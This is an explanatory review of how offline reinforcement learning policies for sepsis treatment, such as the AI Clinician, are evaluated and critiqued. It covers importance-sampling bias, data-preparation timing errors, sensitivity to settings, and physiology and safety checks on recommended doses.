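Jeter and colleagues made a related objection about very sick patients, some of whom die despite good care. These deaths count against the clinicians, but they have almost no weight in the AI policy's evaluation if the policy would have treated the patients differently. A policy could therefore look better than it is by recommending different treatments from the doctors' in difficult cases.

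Komorowski and colleagues answered that little can be inferred when two policies differ, regardless of which one was right, and that they saw no sign that weighted importance sampling favored the AI policy's healthier patients. They acknowledged that the method may be biased and that the confidence intervals may share the bias, but they considered it about the best available and were open to others.

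"Game" is too strong a word, because policy iteration didn't use the importance weights. But the developers chose the final policy by its weighted estimate, which favors policies that happen to match the treatment of patients who did well. Testing on the second database didn't remove the estimator's bias, because it again dropped every patient whose treatment didn't match the policy. The reply was right that the rule for dropping patients is neutral in form, but in practice treatment is much less likely to match throughout a long and complicated illness than for a patient who recovers in a day.

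As new evidence of caution, the developers reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors in the training data had taken the advised action more than 5% of the time. This does show that most of the advice wasn't exotic, but 5% is a low threshold, since choosing at random among the 25 possible actions would give each one 4%. In the other 237 states, doctors had taken the advised action 5% of the time or less. The figure is also of little help in judging the evaluation, which depends on whole stays. A doctor who takes the advised action 5% of the time will take it three times in a row once in 8,000 attempts.

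### One patient, and an attempt to reproduce the system

Jeter and colleagues built their own version to see what the doses looked like. They used 5,366 patients from the Boston database, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors, and divided the records into 1-hour blocks. Their best policy scored 40, while the clinicians scored between 15 and 20. They then plotted the stay of one patient, whose mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35. The policy advised no treatment during those hours. Jeter and colleagues concluded that it had failed to learn why low blood pressure calls for treatment, despite its high estimated value.

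The developers called the example "cherry-picked", and it came from a different model. They also thought the patient was unusual, because the doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. Something missing from the data probably explained that decision. They objected that the reproduction by Jeter and colleagues used a small, unusually sick part of the original population. Deciding whether to start a drug at all is one of the hardest parts of a doctor's job, and a dataset in which every patient eventually gets both drugs is poorly suited to studying that decision.

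The developers have the stronger argument on these points. One patient from another group's model cannot show how the AI Clinician behaves, and a study with different patients and time steps is not a failed replication. The example reveals more about evaluation, because a policy that ignored prolonged low blood pressure still appeared to outperform the doctors by a wide margin. Jeter and colleagues built their own version partly because they did not receive a link to the original code, which they had requested in October 2018, until four days before posting their critique.

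The critics also objected to the reward, which depended only on survival and ignored blood pressure during treatment. The developers replied that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes made long-term survival worse. That is a good defence, but a reward based only on survival gives the learner very little information about individual decisions.

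Another complaint was that the 2018 paper gave no evidence that the transition model fitted the data. The developers responded by simulating 2.5 million patients, treated as the clinicians would have treated them. In the simulation, 22.47% died and the average stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 22.5% and 14.42 steps in reality. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model made by counting recorded transitions will reproduce the overall death rate almost automatically if it also follows the recorded treatment choices. The test does not show whether the model can predict what happens under different choices, and the learned policy depends on those predictions.

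Jeter and colleagues wrongly calculated that 83.5% of patients in the second database had sepsis, a figure they themselves called absurd. The developers pointed out that this calculation left out more than 900,000 patients without signs of infection, and that including them lowers the figure to about 10.4%. The developers had excluded many hospitals that didn't record how fast the drug pumps were running. The remaining hospitals' records were still inconsistent, with more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions.

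### Mortality and distance from the advised dose

The developers also cited the finding that mortality was lowest when the doses given matched the AI Clinician's advice. Mortality forms a U shape when plotted against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended, but confounding by indication can also produce that shape.

Gottesman and colleagues tested this by drawing the plot for a policy they had learned from the data, one that chose doses at random, and one that never gave treatment. All three produced similar curves, and the curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

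The no-treatment result arises because the distance from the advised dose is just the dose the patient got, and sicker patients get larger doses. The results for the other policies arise from how researchers group the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large. Gottesman and colleagues divided the nonzero doses into four groups with equal numbers of doses, so the typical dose in each of the lower three groups was close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommends the highest group, its advice is hard to tell apart from no treatment.

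Suppose a policy advises a dose of 0.02 for everyone. Mildly ill patients who got nothing received 0.02 less than advised, and 5% of them die. Severely ill patients who got 0.60 received 0.58 more than advised, and 40% of them die. The death rate rises steeply with the gap between the dose given and the dose advised, even though the advice is the same for every patient.

The AI Clinician's curve is therefore evidence for its policy only if random doses don't produce a similar one, and the 2018 paper plotted the curve only for the AI policy. The curve may still not be an artefact, because Gottesman and colleagues tested their own policy, not the AI Clinician's. Jeter and colleagues also noticed that the fluid curves differed between the two databases. In the Boston data, patients who got about 1.2 litres less than advised died nearly twice as often, but in the second database the same shortfall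 made no visible difference. The curves would probably agree better if they measured the effect of the doses.

### Later estimates in sepsis

The problem affected other systems too. In *Position* (2024), Luo and colleagues reported more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation method and with how the researchers set up the states and rewards, and a random policy sometimes beat the learned ones.

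Researchers now often report several estimators together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four because each trades off bias and variance differently. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a policy for fluids and vasopressors that scored higher than the clinicians by weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and a weighted doubly robust estimator. In a 2026 UCLA thesis, *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, however, estimates from weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation varied substantially, and the confidence intervals of the competing policies overlapped.

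Agreement between estimators rules out some errors, such as a result produced entirely by a few extreme weights. But the estimators all use the same records and assume that the state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says this assumption is likely to fail in the Boston sepsis data, because doctors probably used information that the database lacks. If it does fail, all three estimates can be wrong even when they agree.

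### A false gain under fitted Q-evaluation

In Rhee's stroke study, the apparent gain shrank from 0.0101 to 0.0025 after the reward was adjusted for each patient's prognosis. The study used fitted Q-evaluation throughout because importance sampling wasn't practical. Each patient had only two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, but some treatments were rare (2.5% of patients got an anticoagulant alone), and the effective sample size was 0.21% of the sample. The learning algorithms' own Q-values weren't a substitute either, because over about 450 training runs they were between 5 and 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

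Rhee had already chosen the more careful method when the false gain appeared. To find its source, Rhee adjusted the two parts of the reward separately. Adjusting only the final part, based on disability at three months, turned the gain of 0.0101 into a loss of 0.0065. Adjusting the penalty for early deterioration as well produced a gain of 0.0025. The same happened with disability at one year, measured in 35,744 patients, where a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004. A separate analysis that didn't use reinforcement learning found no significant reduction in further strokes for any of the treatments compared.

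One point on the seven-level disability scale is worth 0.167 in the reward, so even the original gain was about a sixteenth of a point. An effect that small, which changes sign when someone redefines part of the reward, does not justify changing prescriptions. Rhee admits that the adjustment may have removed some real benefit, perhaps up to 27%, but restoring it would still leave a very small effect.

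Rhee proposes a checklist in which researchers confirm results with fitted Q-evaluation and treat importance sampling as unreliable if the effective sample size is below 10% of the sample. The checklist also includes testing how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result, adjusting the reward for prognosis, comparing the result with those of other causal methods, and checking whether subgroup effects are stable. The AI Clinician paper reported only weighted importance sampling, so its result remains unconfirmed. That result may not have the same fault as the stroke estimate, which came from a different disease and a much smaller gap. The checklist is based on a single registry, and nobody has validated it elsewhere.

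### Policies made from doctors' common choices

Another response is to start with policies that can be evaluated from the records. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, trained a decision tree to predict which treatment doctors would choose. The tree uses a series of simple questions, such as what treatment a patient had last, to sort patients into groups with similar treatment patterns. The simplest policy gives everyone in a group the treatment that doctors most often chose for that group.

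A looser version keeps the k most common treatments and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

π_e(a|s) = π_b(a|s) / Z if a is among the k most common actions in state s, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the combined probability of those k actions. If doctors choose three treatments 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, the policy with k = 2 chooses the first 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. As k grows, the policy approaches what doctors already do.

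Matsson and colleagues tried this on 11,482 sepsis patients from the Boston database, using up to 24 hours of data per patient and preparing it with the AI Clinician's published code. They repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the data and compared the results with those of several reinforcement learning methods. The reward was again +100 or −100, so each value can be converted into an implied death rate.

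| Policy | Estimated value (middle half of splits) | Implied deaths | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 14.2% | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 13.0% | 64 |
| Two most common | 74.6 (72.0 to 79.4) | 12.7% | 278 |
| Three most common | 75.1 (73.7 to 76.6) | 12.5% | 629 |
| Q-learning on clustered states | 86.0 (80.3 to 92.3) | 7.0% | 14 |
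| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 5.4% | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.1% | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest value in the table. If that estimate were right, choosing doses at random would prevent more than nine in ten deaths from sepsis. But its effective sample size is 1.6, so it mostly reflects one or two patients whose treatment happened to match the random policy and who survived. Q-learning on clustered states, the method in the table most similar to the AI Clinician, scores 86.0 with an effective sample size of 14 out of 2,297. The two studies differ in discounting and length of stay, so the similarity to the AI Clinician's 84.5 may be a coincidence, but the result shows how easily a value of that size can come from very few patients.

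The policies with two and three common treatments meet Rhee's 10% standard, at 12% and 27%. The policy with only the most common treatment reaches 3%, and the reinforcement learning policies are all below 1%. The method worked better in rheumatoid arthritis, where treatment decisions are months apart and patients often stay on the same drug. There, the policy of always choosing the most common treatment had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for reinforcement learning, and its estimated advantage over current practice was larger than the variation between splits.

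The policy limited to three common treatments would prevent an estimated two deaths or slightly fewer per hundred sepsis patients, and even this modest gain may not be real. Doctors who chose an uncommon treatment may have seen something alarming that the database missed. Excluding uncommon treatments removes their patients from the estimate, and the remaining patients would look healthier even if the treatments made no difference. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounders could remain. When they instead picked whichever of the three treatments had the best recorded outcomes, the estimated value rose to 85.3, but the effective sample size fell from 629 to 7.

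A policy of this kind can reduce arbitrary variation between doctors, but it cannot recommend a treatment that few of them have tried. In the 237 states where doctors had taken the AI Clinician's advised action 5% of the time or less, that action would seldom be among the three most common, so the policy would usually leave it out. Old records provide the least evidence about these recommendations, and testing them would require new patients.

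## How data preparation changes what sepsis policies recommend

Researchers have to convert each hospital record into a sequence of states and actions before a learner can use it. Most sepsis studies follow the AI Clinician in using 4-hour windows and 25 dose combinations. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) notes that this line of work has consistently used the same data and definitions, and the paper's own preprocessing code is largely copied from an earlier project. Shared code makes studies easier to compare, but a mistake in it can spread to many of them.

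### The timing error

In May 2026, Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo reported that much of the field had made the same timing error. The faulty procedure summarizes all the measurements from a time window as the patient's state and records the treatment given during that window as the action. The learning algorithm treats the action as a response to the state, but some of the measurements were taken after the treatment, so the state partly reflects the treatment's effects.

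Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 mmHg at hour 1, which is dangerously low. The doctor starts a vasopressor at hour 2, and by hour 3 the pressure is 75. At hour 4 the doctor stops the drug, and the pressure stays at about 71 until hour 8. If the data are averaged over 4-hour windows, the pressure is 65 in the first window and 71 in the second.

| State | Action in the faulty data | Action in the corrected data |
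|---|---|---|
| Window 1 (hours 0–4), average 65 | Vasopressor, given in hours 0–4 | No drug, in hours 4–8 |
| Window 2 (hours 4–8), average 71 | No drug, in hours 4–8 | Whatever the doctor gives in hours 8–12 |

The doctor gave a vasopressor in response to a pressure of 55, and the average reached 65 only because the drug worked, but the faulty data record the drug as a response to a pressure of 65. A policy running in a hospital would calculate the average at hour 4 and use it to choose the treatment for hours 4 to 8, when this doctor gave nothing.

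The fix is to pair each state with the treatment given in the next window, so that the state's measurements all come before the treatment. If o_k summarizes the measurements in window k and u_k is the treatment given in that window, the faulty data consist of steps (o_k, u_k, o_{k+1}) and the corrected data of steps (o_k, u_{k+1}, o_{k+1}).

The error can lead a policy to recommend a drug too little or too much. If a drug raises blood pressure within the window, the improvement is already part of the state, so the algorithm doesn't count it as an effect of the drug. Patients whose average blood pressure is still low despite the drug are often those who responded badly to it, so the drug may look useless for low blood pressure. In other states, the drug may look safer than it is, because the patients who appear stable include those it has just stabilized.

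According to Emory University's announcement, about 80% of the papers that the four researchers examined had made the error, including some of their own. Policies learned from the faulty data advised too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Correcting the error reduced simulated mortality by 8 to 10%. The size of that reduction depends on how well the simulation represents sepsis, but the data preparation is wrong regardless, because a policy can't use measurements that nobody has taken yet.

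Testing on new patients, even from another hospital, doesn't expose the problem if the same code prepared their records. Weighted importance sampling, for example, gives weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy's advice. In faulty test data, the advice for hours 0 to 4 is based on measurements up to hour 4, including the patient's response to whatever the doctor gave. The resulting estimate is therefore for a policy that uses measurements from up to four hours in the future.

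Lu, Shahn and colleagues had addressed this danger earlier, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020). They ended each window at the moment of treatment and moved any later measurements into the next one. They said this was rare in reinforcement learning but necessary.

### A simulated trial of fixed time windows

Shifting the action fixes one problem, but the data can still misrepresent cause and effect. Suppose a patient is stable until hour 5, when the blood pressure suddenly drops, and the doctor starts a vasopressor within minutes. In the corrected data, the state comes from hours 0 to 4 and looks normal, the action is a vasopressor, and the next state, from hours 4 to 8, contains the drop. The drug therefore appears to have caused the low pressure it was meant to treat.

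Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin, using records from 12,238 intensive care patients and the shifted alignment. They looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a decrease. Staff responded a median of 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. In more than 70% of cases, the reading and the response fell in the same window. The share was high even with 1-hour windows and rose with longer ones. Averaging also hid dangerous readings. A glucose of 3 mmol/L is too low and one of 11 is too high, but their average of 7 is normal.

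To find out whether this harms patients, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some animal studies. They split its 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test. A moderately good policy made treatment decisions in place of a doctor, at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. They then trained three learning algorithms on the resulting records, either in their original form or divided into regular intervals of 10 minutes, 2 hours or 4 hours. They repeated each experiment 50 times and tried the learned policies on the test patients.

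The two algorithms that try to improve on the recorded treatment did best with the original records, and clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. With 4-hour windows, every algorithm did worse than the doctor it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than with the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns fairly accurately on the original records, but on the windowed data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those of the simulated doctor for policies that at best matched the doctor.

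This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers could use the simulator to compare the estimates with what the policies actually did. But the test was harsh, since the simulated doctor made a decision about once an hour on average and a 4-hour window merged three or four of them. The intervals were also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The patients had diabetes, so the 60% figure doesn't carry over to sepsis. The evaluation failed because it used the same distorted records as the learner, and that problem probably does carry over.

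Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times. The learner can then discount the future by the time that actually passes, using the target

r + γ^Δt max Q(s′, a′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* describes how to adapt nearly any offline method that estimates values in this way. Few researchers do so. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data into regular intervals and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

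### Information that more patients cannot restore

Averaging can also make a policy impossible to evaluate, no matter how many patients are in the data. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) proved a general result of this kind for a single treatment decision in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*. When data preparation merges several patient histories into one record, a policy's value can be determined only if the importance weight for each action, π_e/π_b, is the same for all the merged histories.

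Suppose half of a set of patients have blood pressure falling from 80 to 50, and the other half have pressure rising from 50 to 80. Both groups average 65, so they look the same in the prepared data. Doctors gave a drug to half of each group. A new policy would give it only to patients whose pressure is falling, so a treated patient should have a weight of 2 if their pressure was falling and 0 if it was rising. An evaluator who has only the averages can't tell which weight to use.

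A 70% survival rate among both treated and untreated patients could arise in two very different ways. In one, the drug raises survival from 50% to 90% when pressure is falling and lowers it from 90% to 50% when pressure is rising, so 90% of patients would survive under the new policy. In the other, the effects are reversed and only 50% would survive. The prepared data would look the same in both cases, even with a million patients.

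### Steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours

Shorter windows preserve more detail but divide a stay into more decisions, giving the doctor and the policy more chances to differ. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared four window lengths on 18,377 intensive care stays, using the corrected alignment. The learner could not choose actions that doctors had rarely taken in similar states. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting in the evaluation, so the values can be read as survival percentages. The clinicians' policy scored 94.1.

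Sun and Tang also tested policies learned with one window length on data prepared with another. For each combination, they chose a policy by balancing its estimated value against its effective sample size (shown in brackets).

| Window used for learning | 1-hour test data | 2-hour test data | 4-hour test data | 8-hour test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
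| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude, on weak evidence, that policies learned with 1-hour and 2-hour windows performed best overall. Of the 16 confidence intervals, 15 include the clinicians' score of 94.09, and the other begins at 94.12. The highest score, 97.6, also has the smallest effective sample size.

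The ranking also depended on how the learner estimated doctors' habits. For the policies in the table, it looked up similar patients. When Sun and Tang used a neural network instead during learning, the order of the four window lengths on 1-hour test data reversed completely, with 8-hour windows moving from last to first and 4-hour windows from first to last. The study therefore gives better evidence that these choices matter than that any one window length is right.

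### From intensive care to the emergency department

The 4-hour window suits the first hours of sepsis even less well. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, including Komorowski, point out that pivotal moments in sepsis care occur in the emergency department. They used the AI Clinician, which had learned from intensive care records, to examine whether emergency department data are adequate for such a policy.

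The AI Clinician's design suggests why the move is hard. It relies partly on blood tests and earlier treatments, and a patient who has just arrived may have few of either on record. Its 4-hour time steps are also too long for some of the decisions that matter there. The two groups in the ARISE FLUIDS trial typically started vasopressors only an hour apart. Both starting times could easily fall within the same time step, and two patients on the same dose would then appear to have received the same treatment. Training a policy on such data cannot reveal whether the extra hour made a difference.

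### Treatment history, rewards and random seeds

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of several other choices. They trained a deep Q-learning system, which uses a neural network to estimate Q, on data from 7,956 sepsis patients in the Boston database. Their standard version used 1-hour windows and rewarded any fall in the patient's predicted risk of death. They then changed one part at a time and compared how often each policy recommended each dose, rather than relying on estimated values.

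The largest change came from leaving past treatment out of the state. Doctors gave a vasopressor in 16% of the 1-hour windows, and the standard policy recommended one in 60%. Without treatment history, the policy recommended a vasopressor every time and fluid almost every time, which would obviously be harmful. Lu and colleagues' plausible explanation is that patients who have already had a lot of treatment tend to do worse, and their doctors are more reluctant to give them more. If the state omits that earlier treatment, further treatment looks better than it is. All three earlier deep Q-learning studies of sepsis that they examined had left out treatment history.

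With 4-hour windows, the policy recommended vasopressors 71% of the time instead of 60%. Some of this increase is expected, because a longer window is more likely to contain a dose, and the doctors' own figure rose from 16% to 26%. Window length alone is less likely to explain the change in fluids, where the policy's figure rose from 32% to 68% while the doctors' rose only from 40% to 49%.

The choice of reward also affected what the policies recommended. Lu and colleagues tried rewards based on long-term survival and organ function at the end of the stay. In one version, the policy recommended the highest dose of fluid 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the standard policy. Part of the difference may come from how they selected the final policies, since they could not use the same evaluation method for both. Researchers have not agreed on a reward for sepsis. *Learning Preference-Based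 Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) lists survival alone, a combination of SOFA score and blood lactate, and a general early-warning score among the common choices.

Some of the variation had no medical basis. Lu and colleagues trained the standard version five times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting values. The resulting policies recommended a vasopressor in 52% to 73% of windows and the highest dose in 8% to 23%. Their estimated values were similar, so the evaluation gave little reason to prefer one policy over another. Replacing the component that summarized the patient's history with a close alternative raised recommended vasopressor use from 60% to 77%.

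The random division of patients and gaps in treatment records are other sources of variation that are easy to overlook. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) reports dividing patients into training and test groups without fixing the random seed, so anyone repeating the work could get different groups. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) explains that a missing drug entry makes the doctor appear to have given a lower dose, which shifts the estimated value of both the true dose and the recorded one.

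### Which departures survive

If a policy recommends a high dose when trained with one random seed and no drug when trained with another, the recommendation is not evidence about the patient. Changing the reward can also change the recommendation, but two rewards can represent different medical goals, and a doctor may have good reason to prefer one. A change caused by the timing error is a mistake that should be corrected.

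Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations shared by policies learned under many reasonable settings, then having clinicians assess them and epidemiologists estimate their effects with more stable methods. The policies agree fairly well on a general preference for more vasopressor. This preference appeared with all five random seeds, both window lengths and both ways of summarizing the patient's history, as well as in the AI Clinician.

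But agreement doesn't rule out an error that all the versions share. Both of Lu and colleagues' main versions were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to the least ill patients, those with SOFA scores below 5. For the sickest patients, both versions rarely recommended the highest doses, which doctors commonly gave. Lu and colleagues suspected that the policies had not properly accounted for how ill the patients were, and trying more seeds would not have fixed that.

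## Checking sepsis policies against physiology and safety rules

Researchers can check whether an unusual dose makes medical sense even when they can't tell from old records whether it would help. For example, withholding all treatment from a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing is usually a bad idea, however high the policy's estimated value. These checks avoid the problems of off-policy evaluation because they don't use it, but they are limited by doctors' understanding of sepsis.

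### Doses that break a safety rule

Festor and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, worked with expert clinicians to define four kinds of unsafe dose, two too low and two too high. They then counted how often doctors had given such doses, and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended them, at 984,269 decision points from the Boston database. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to whether a patient has enough fluid.

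| Patient's condition | Dose counted as unsafe | How often doctors gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 54% of 29,089 decisions |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 3% of 118,869 |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 37% of 9,409 |

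Doctors made one of these choices at 21,489 decision points, or 2.2% of the total. The AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079. It did better than the doctors in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant.

The team then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the definitions. This penalty discourages unsafe doses but does not prohibit them, and the number of unsafe recommendations fell by only about 6%, to 18,929. The new policy used low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to treat low blood pressure that the original policy would have left untreated.

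A hospital could block these doses, but the definitions of "unsafe" would have to be right for every patient. Festor and colleagues found that when doctors gave an "unsafe" dose by leaving low blood pressure untreated, the patient usually had a low SOFA score and normal-looking blood tests. The doctors may have decided that these patients could tolerate low blood pressure. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure above normal on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. And some dying patients remained in the data despite the team's efforts to exclude them, which makes the doctors look less safe than they were.

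Another weakness of the comparison is that it assesses each recommendation separately, in conditions that the doctors' earlier treatment had produced. A policy that treated patients differently from the start would lead to different conditions, and the count can't measure how often the policy would then recommend something dangerous. The count also covers only the hazards that the team listed, which did not include giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

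Festor and colleagues argue that making the policy safer barely reduced its performance, because its estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. On the AI Clinician's original scale of −100 to +100, 99.5 means almost no deaths and 0 means that about half the patients died. In the original Boston data, 22.5% of patients died. These estimates are too implausible to show how much the safety penalty reduced the policy's performance.

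### Sudden changes in dose

A series of doses can be dangerous even if each one is reasonable. The body clears the vasopressor norepinephrine within minutes, so stopping a large dose abruptly can make blood pressure collapse, while starting one abruptly can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) checked a deep Q-learning policy for the largest possible jump, between no vasopressor and the highest of five dose levels (typically 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute). Doctors had made such a jump in 2.6% of the 2,160 test patients, while the learned policy would have made one in 35%.

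Jia and colleagues attributed the jumps to the policy choosing each dose from the patient's current condition alone. They added the latest change in dose to the state, and added a penalty to the error that the network minimises during training:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The share of patients with the largest jump fell to 7.9%, and the doses became smoother overall. The threshold is very narrow, though. A drop from the highest level to the lowest nonzero one, typically 0.04, is a change of 0.746 and incurs no penalty, although it is almost as abrupt.

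Making the policy safer lowered its estimated value from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the clinicians, so about three-quarters of its apparent advantage disappeared. The safer policy recommended vasopressors 24% of the time, down from 38%, while doctors gave them 15% of the time. Unless abrupt dosing saves lives, which seems unlikely, much of the original advantage was not real.

### Changing one measurement and watching the dose

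Another check is to alter one measurement in a patient's record and see how the recommended dose changes. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) used this check to compare two models trained on the Boston database. The first learned to predict the doctors' next dose from the patient's measurements and earlier doses. The second was not given earlier doses, and learned from rewards as well as from the doctors' choices.

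Their main test used lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Guidelines advise using it to guide treatment, so a sensible policy should usually treat more intensively when lactate is high. The researchers set each patient's lactate value to 15 levels in turn, from very low to very high, and left everything else unchanged. At each level, they calculated the average size of the recommended treatment.

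The second model's treatment rose steadily, by about 10% in total. The imitating model's treatment fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels of lactate and then partly recovered. Ren and Liao describe this as a reduction in vasopressor, but their measure combines vasopressor and fluid, so a lower fluid dose could explain some or all of the fall.

In a separate test of vasopressors alone, the researchers created sicker versions of the patients by lowering their blood pressure, either alone or while also raising their heart rate and lactate. The second model raised the dose more steeply for the sicker versions. The imitating model barely distinguished between the original and sicker versions, and on newer records from the same hospital it gave the sicker versions less vasopressor.

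The standard scores did not indicate a problem. The imitating model predicted the doctors' doses far more accurately (mean squared error of 0.0098 versus 0.0742) and had a slightly higher value under fitted Q-evaluation (65.3 versus 63.4).

Ren and Liao think the imitating model had copied doctors who withdrew treatment from dying patients. Very high lactate often comes shortly before death, when doctors and families may decide to stop treatment and keep the patient comfortable. The records show that the doses fell but not why. A model that imitates these doctors could learn to give less treatment when lactate is high, even to patients who could recover.

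This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. To test it directly, researchers would need to identify the patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, retrain the model without them, and see whether the fall disappeared. The two models also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show that hiding earlier doses solved the problem. The lactate and blood-pressure results come from one training run per model, and Lu and colleagues found that a sepsis policy's doses can change a lot with the random seed.

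The choice of measurement matters too. In a third test, Ren and Liao added random noise to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and counted any change in dose as a fault. But doctors consider the kidneys when they give fluid, so a policy that ignored creatinine would not necessarily be better. Changing one value at a time can also create unrealistic patients, such as one with extremely high lactate and otherwise healthy results.

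### Vasopressors near death

A different system showed the opposite behaviour. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, built some physiology into the state itself. They used a simple model of the circulation in which

mean arterial pressure = stroke volume × heart rate × resistance / 60

Stroke volume is the blood pumped per heartbeat, and resistance is how strongly the vessels oppose the flow. At a heart rate of 90, a stroke volume of 70 ml with a resistance of 0.6 gives a blood pressure of 63 mmHg, and so does a stroke volume of 40 ml with a resistance of 1.05. The first patient has widened vessels and probably needs a vasopressor, while the second may need fluid. A neural network estimated stroke volume and resistance from the patient's history, and the equations converted them back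 into blood pressure and heart rate. The researchers trained the network until the calculated values matched the measured ones. The equations alone can't always distinguish the two cases, so the estimates also depend on patterns in the data.

The learned policies recommended vasopressors more often as blood pressure or the product of stroke volume and resistance fell. This broadly fits the physiology, but it doesn't show that the policies could distinguish the two patients in the example, because the product is the same for both. In patients who later died, the policies recommended vasopressors increasingly often as death approached. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors about 40% of the time on average, and much less in the last 10 hours. The pattern persisted when Nanayakkara and colleagues changed the training method and the learning algorithm.

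The researchers did not conclude that the doctors were wrong because, in their view, the records lacked families' decisions to stop treatment and the reward counted only the patient's condition and survival. Training of this kind does not reward a policy for stopping treatment when a family decides to. The policy's advice may fit the physiology perfectly and still be wrong for a patient who no longer wants intensive care.

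Withdrawal of treatment may also make vasopressors look better than they are. In a hypothetical example, doctors continue the drug in 10 very sick patients, of whom 6 die, and stop it in another 10 they consider beyond help, who all die. Recorded mortality is 60% with the drug and 100% without it, even if the drug made no difference to anyone. This is the reverse of the usual confounding by indication. The same gap in the records could lead a model that imitates doctors to withhold treatment from sick patients, and a model trained to maximize survival to continue it indefinitely.

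### A policy short enough to read

Clinicians can read a short policy in full, but they can't inspect every recommendation of a neural network. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives a short policy for treating low blood pressure from 15,653 intensive care stays in Boston. For each moment when mean arterial pressure was below 65, the method found similar patients and listed each treatment that at least 20 of them had received. If the list contained more than one treatment, doctors had evidently disagreed about what to do. The researchers grouped these moments of disagreement into 19 "decision regions" and learned a policy that chose among no treatment, fluid, vasopressor, and fluid with vasopressor. Outside these regions, the policy followed usual practice.

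Because the policy chose only among common treatments, the records could support a better evaluation. The effective sample size was 705 to 785, depending on the reward, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Like the policies of Matsson and colleagues, this one can't recommend treatments that doctors rarely use.

In 10 of the 19 regions, doctors most often gave a vasopressor, with or without fluid. The learned policies tended to recommend this in only 7 or 8. Zhang and colleagues tried three rewards, based on survival, estimated risk of death and blood pressure, which produced largely similar policies.

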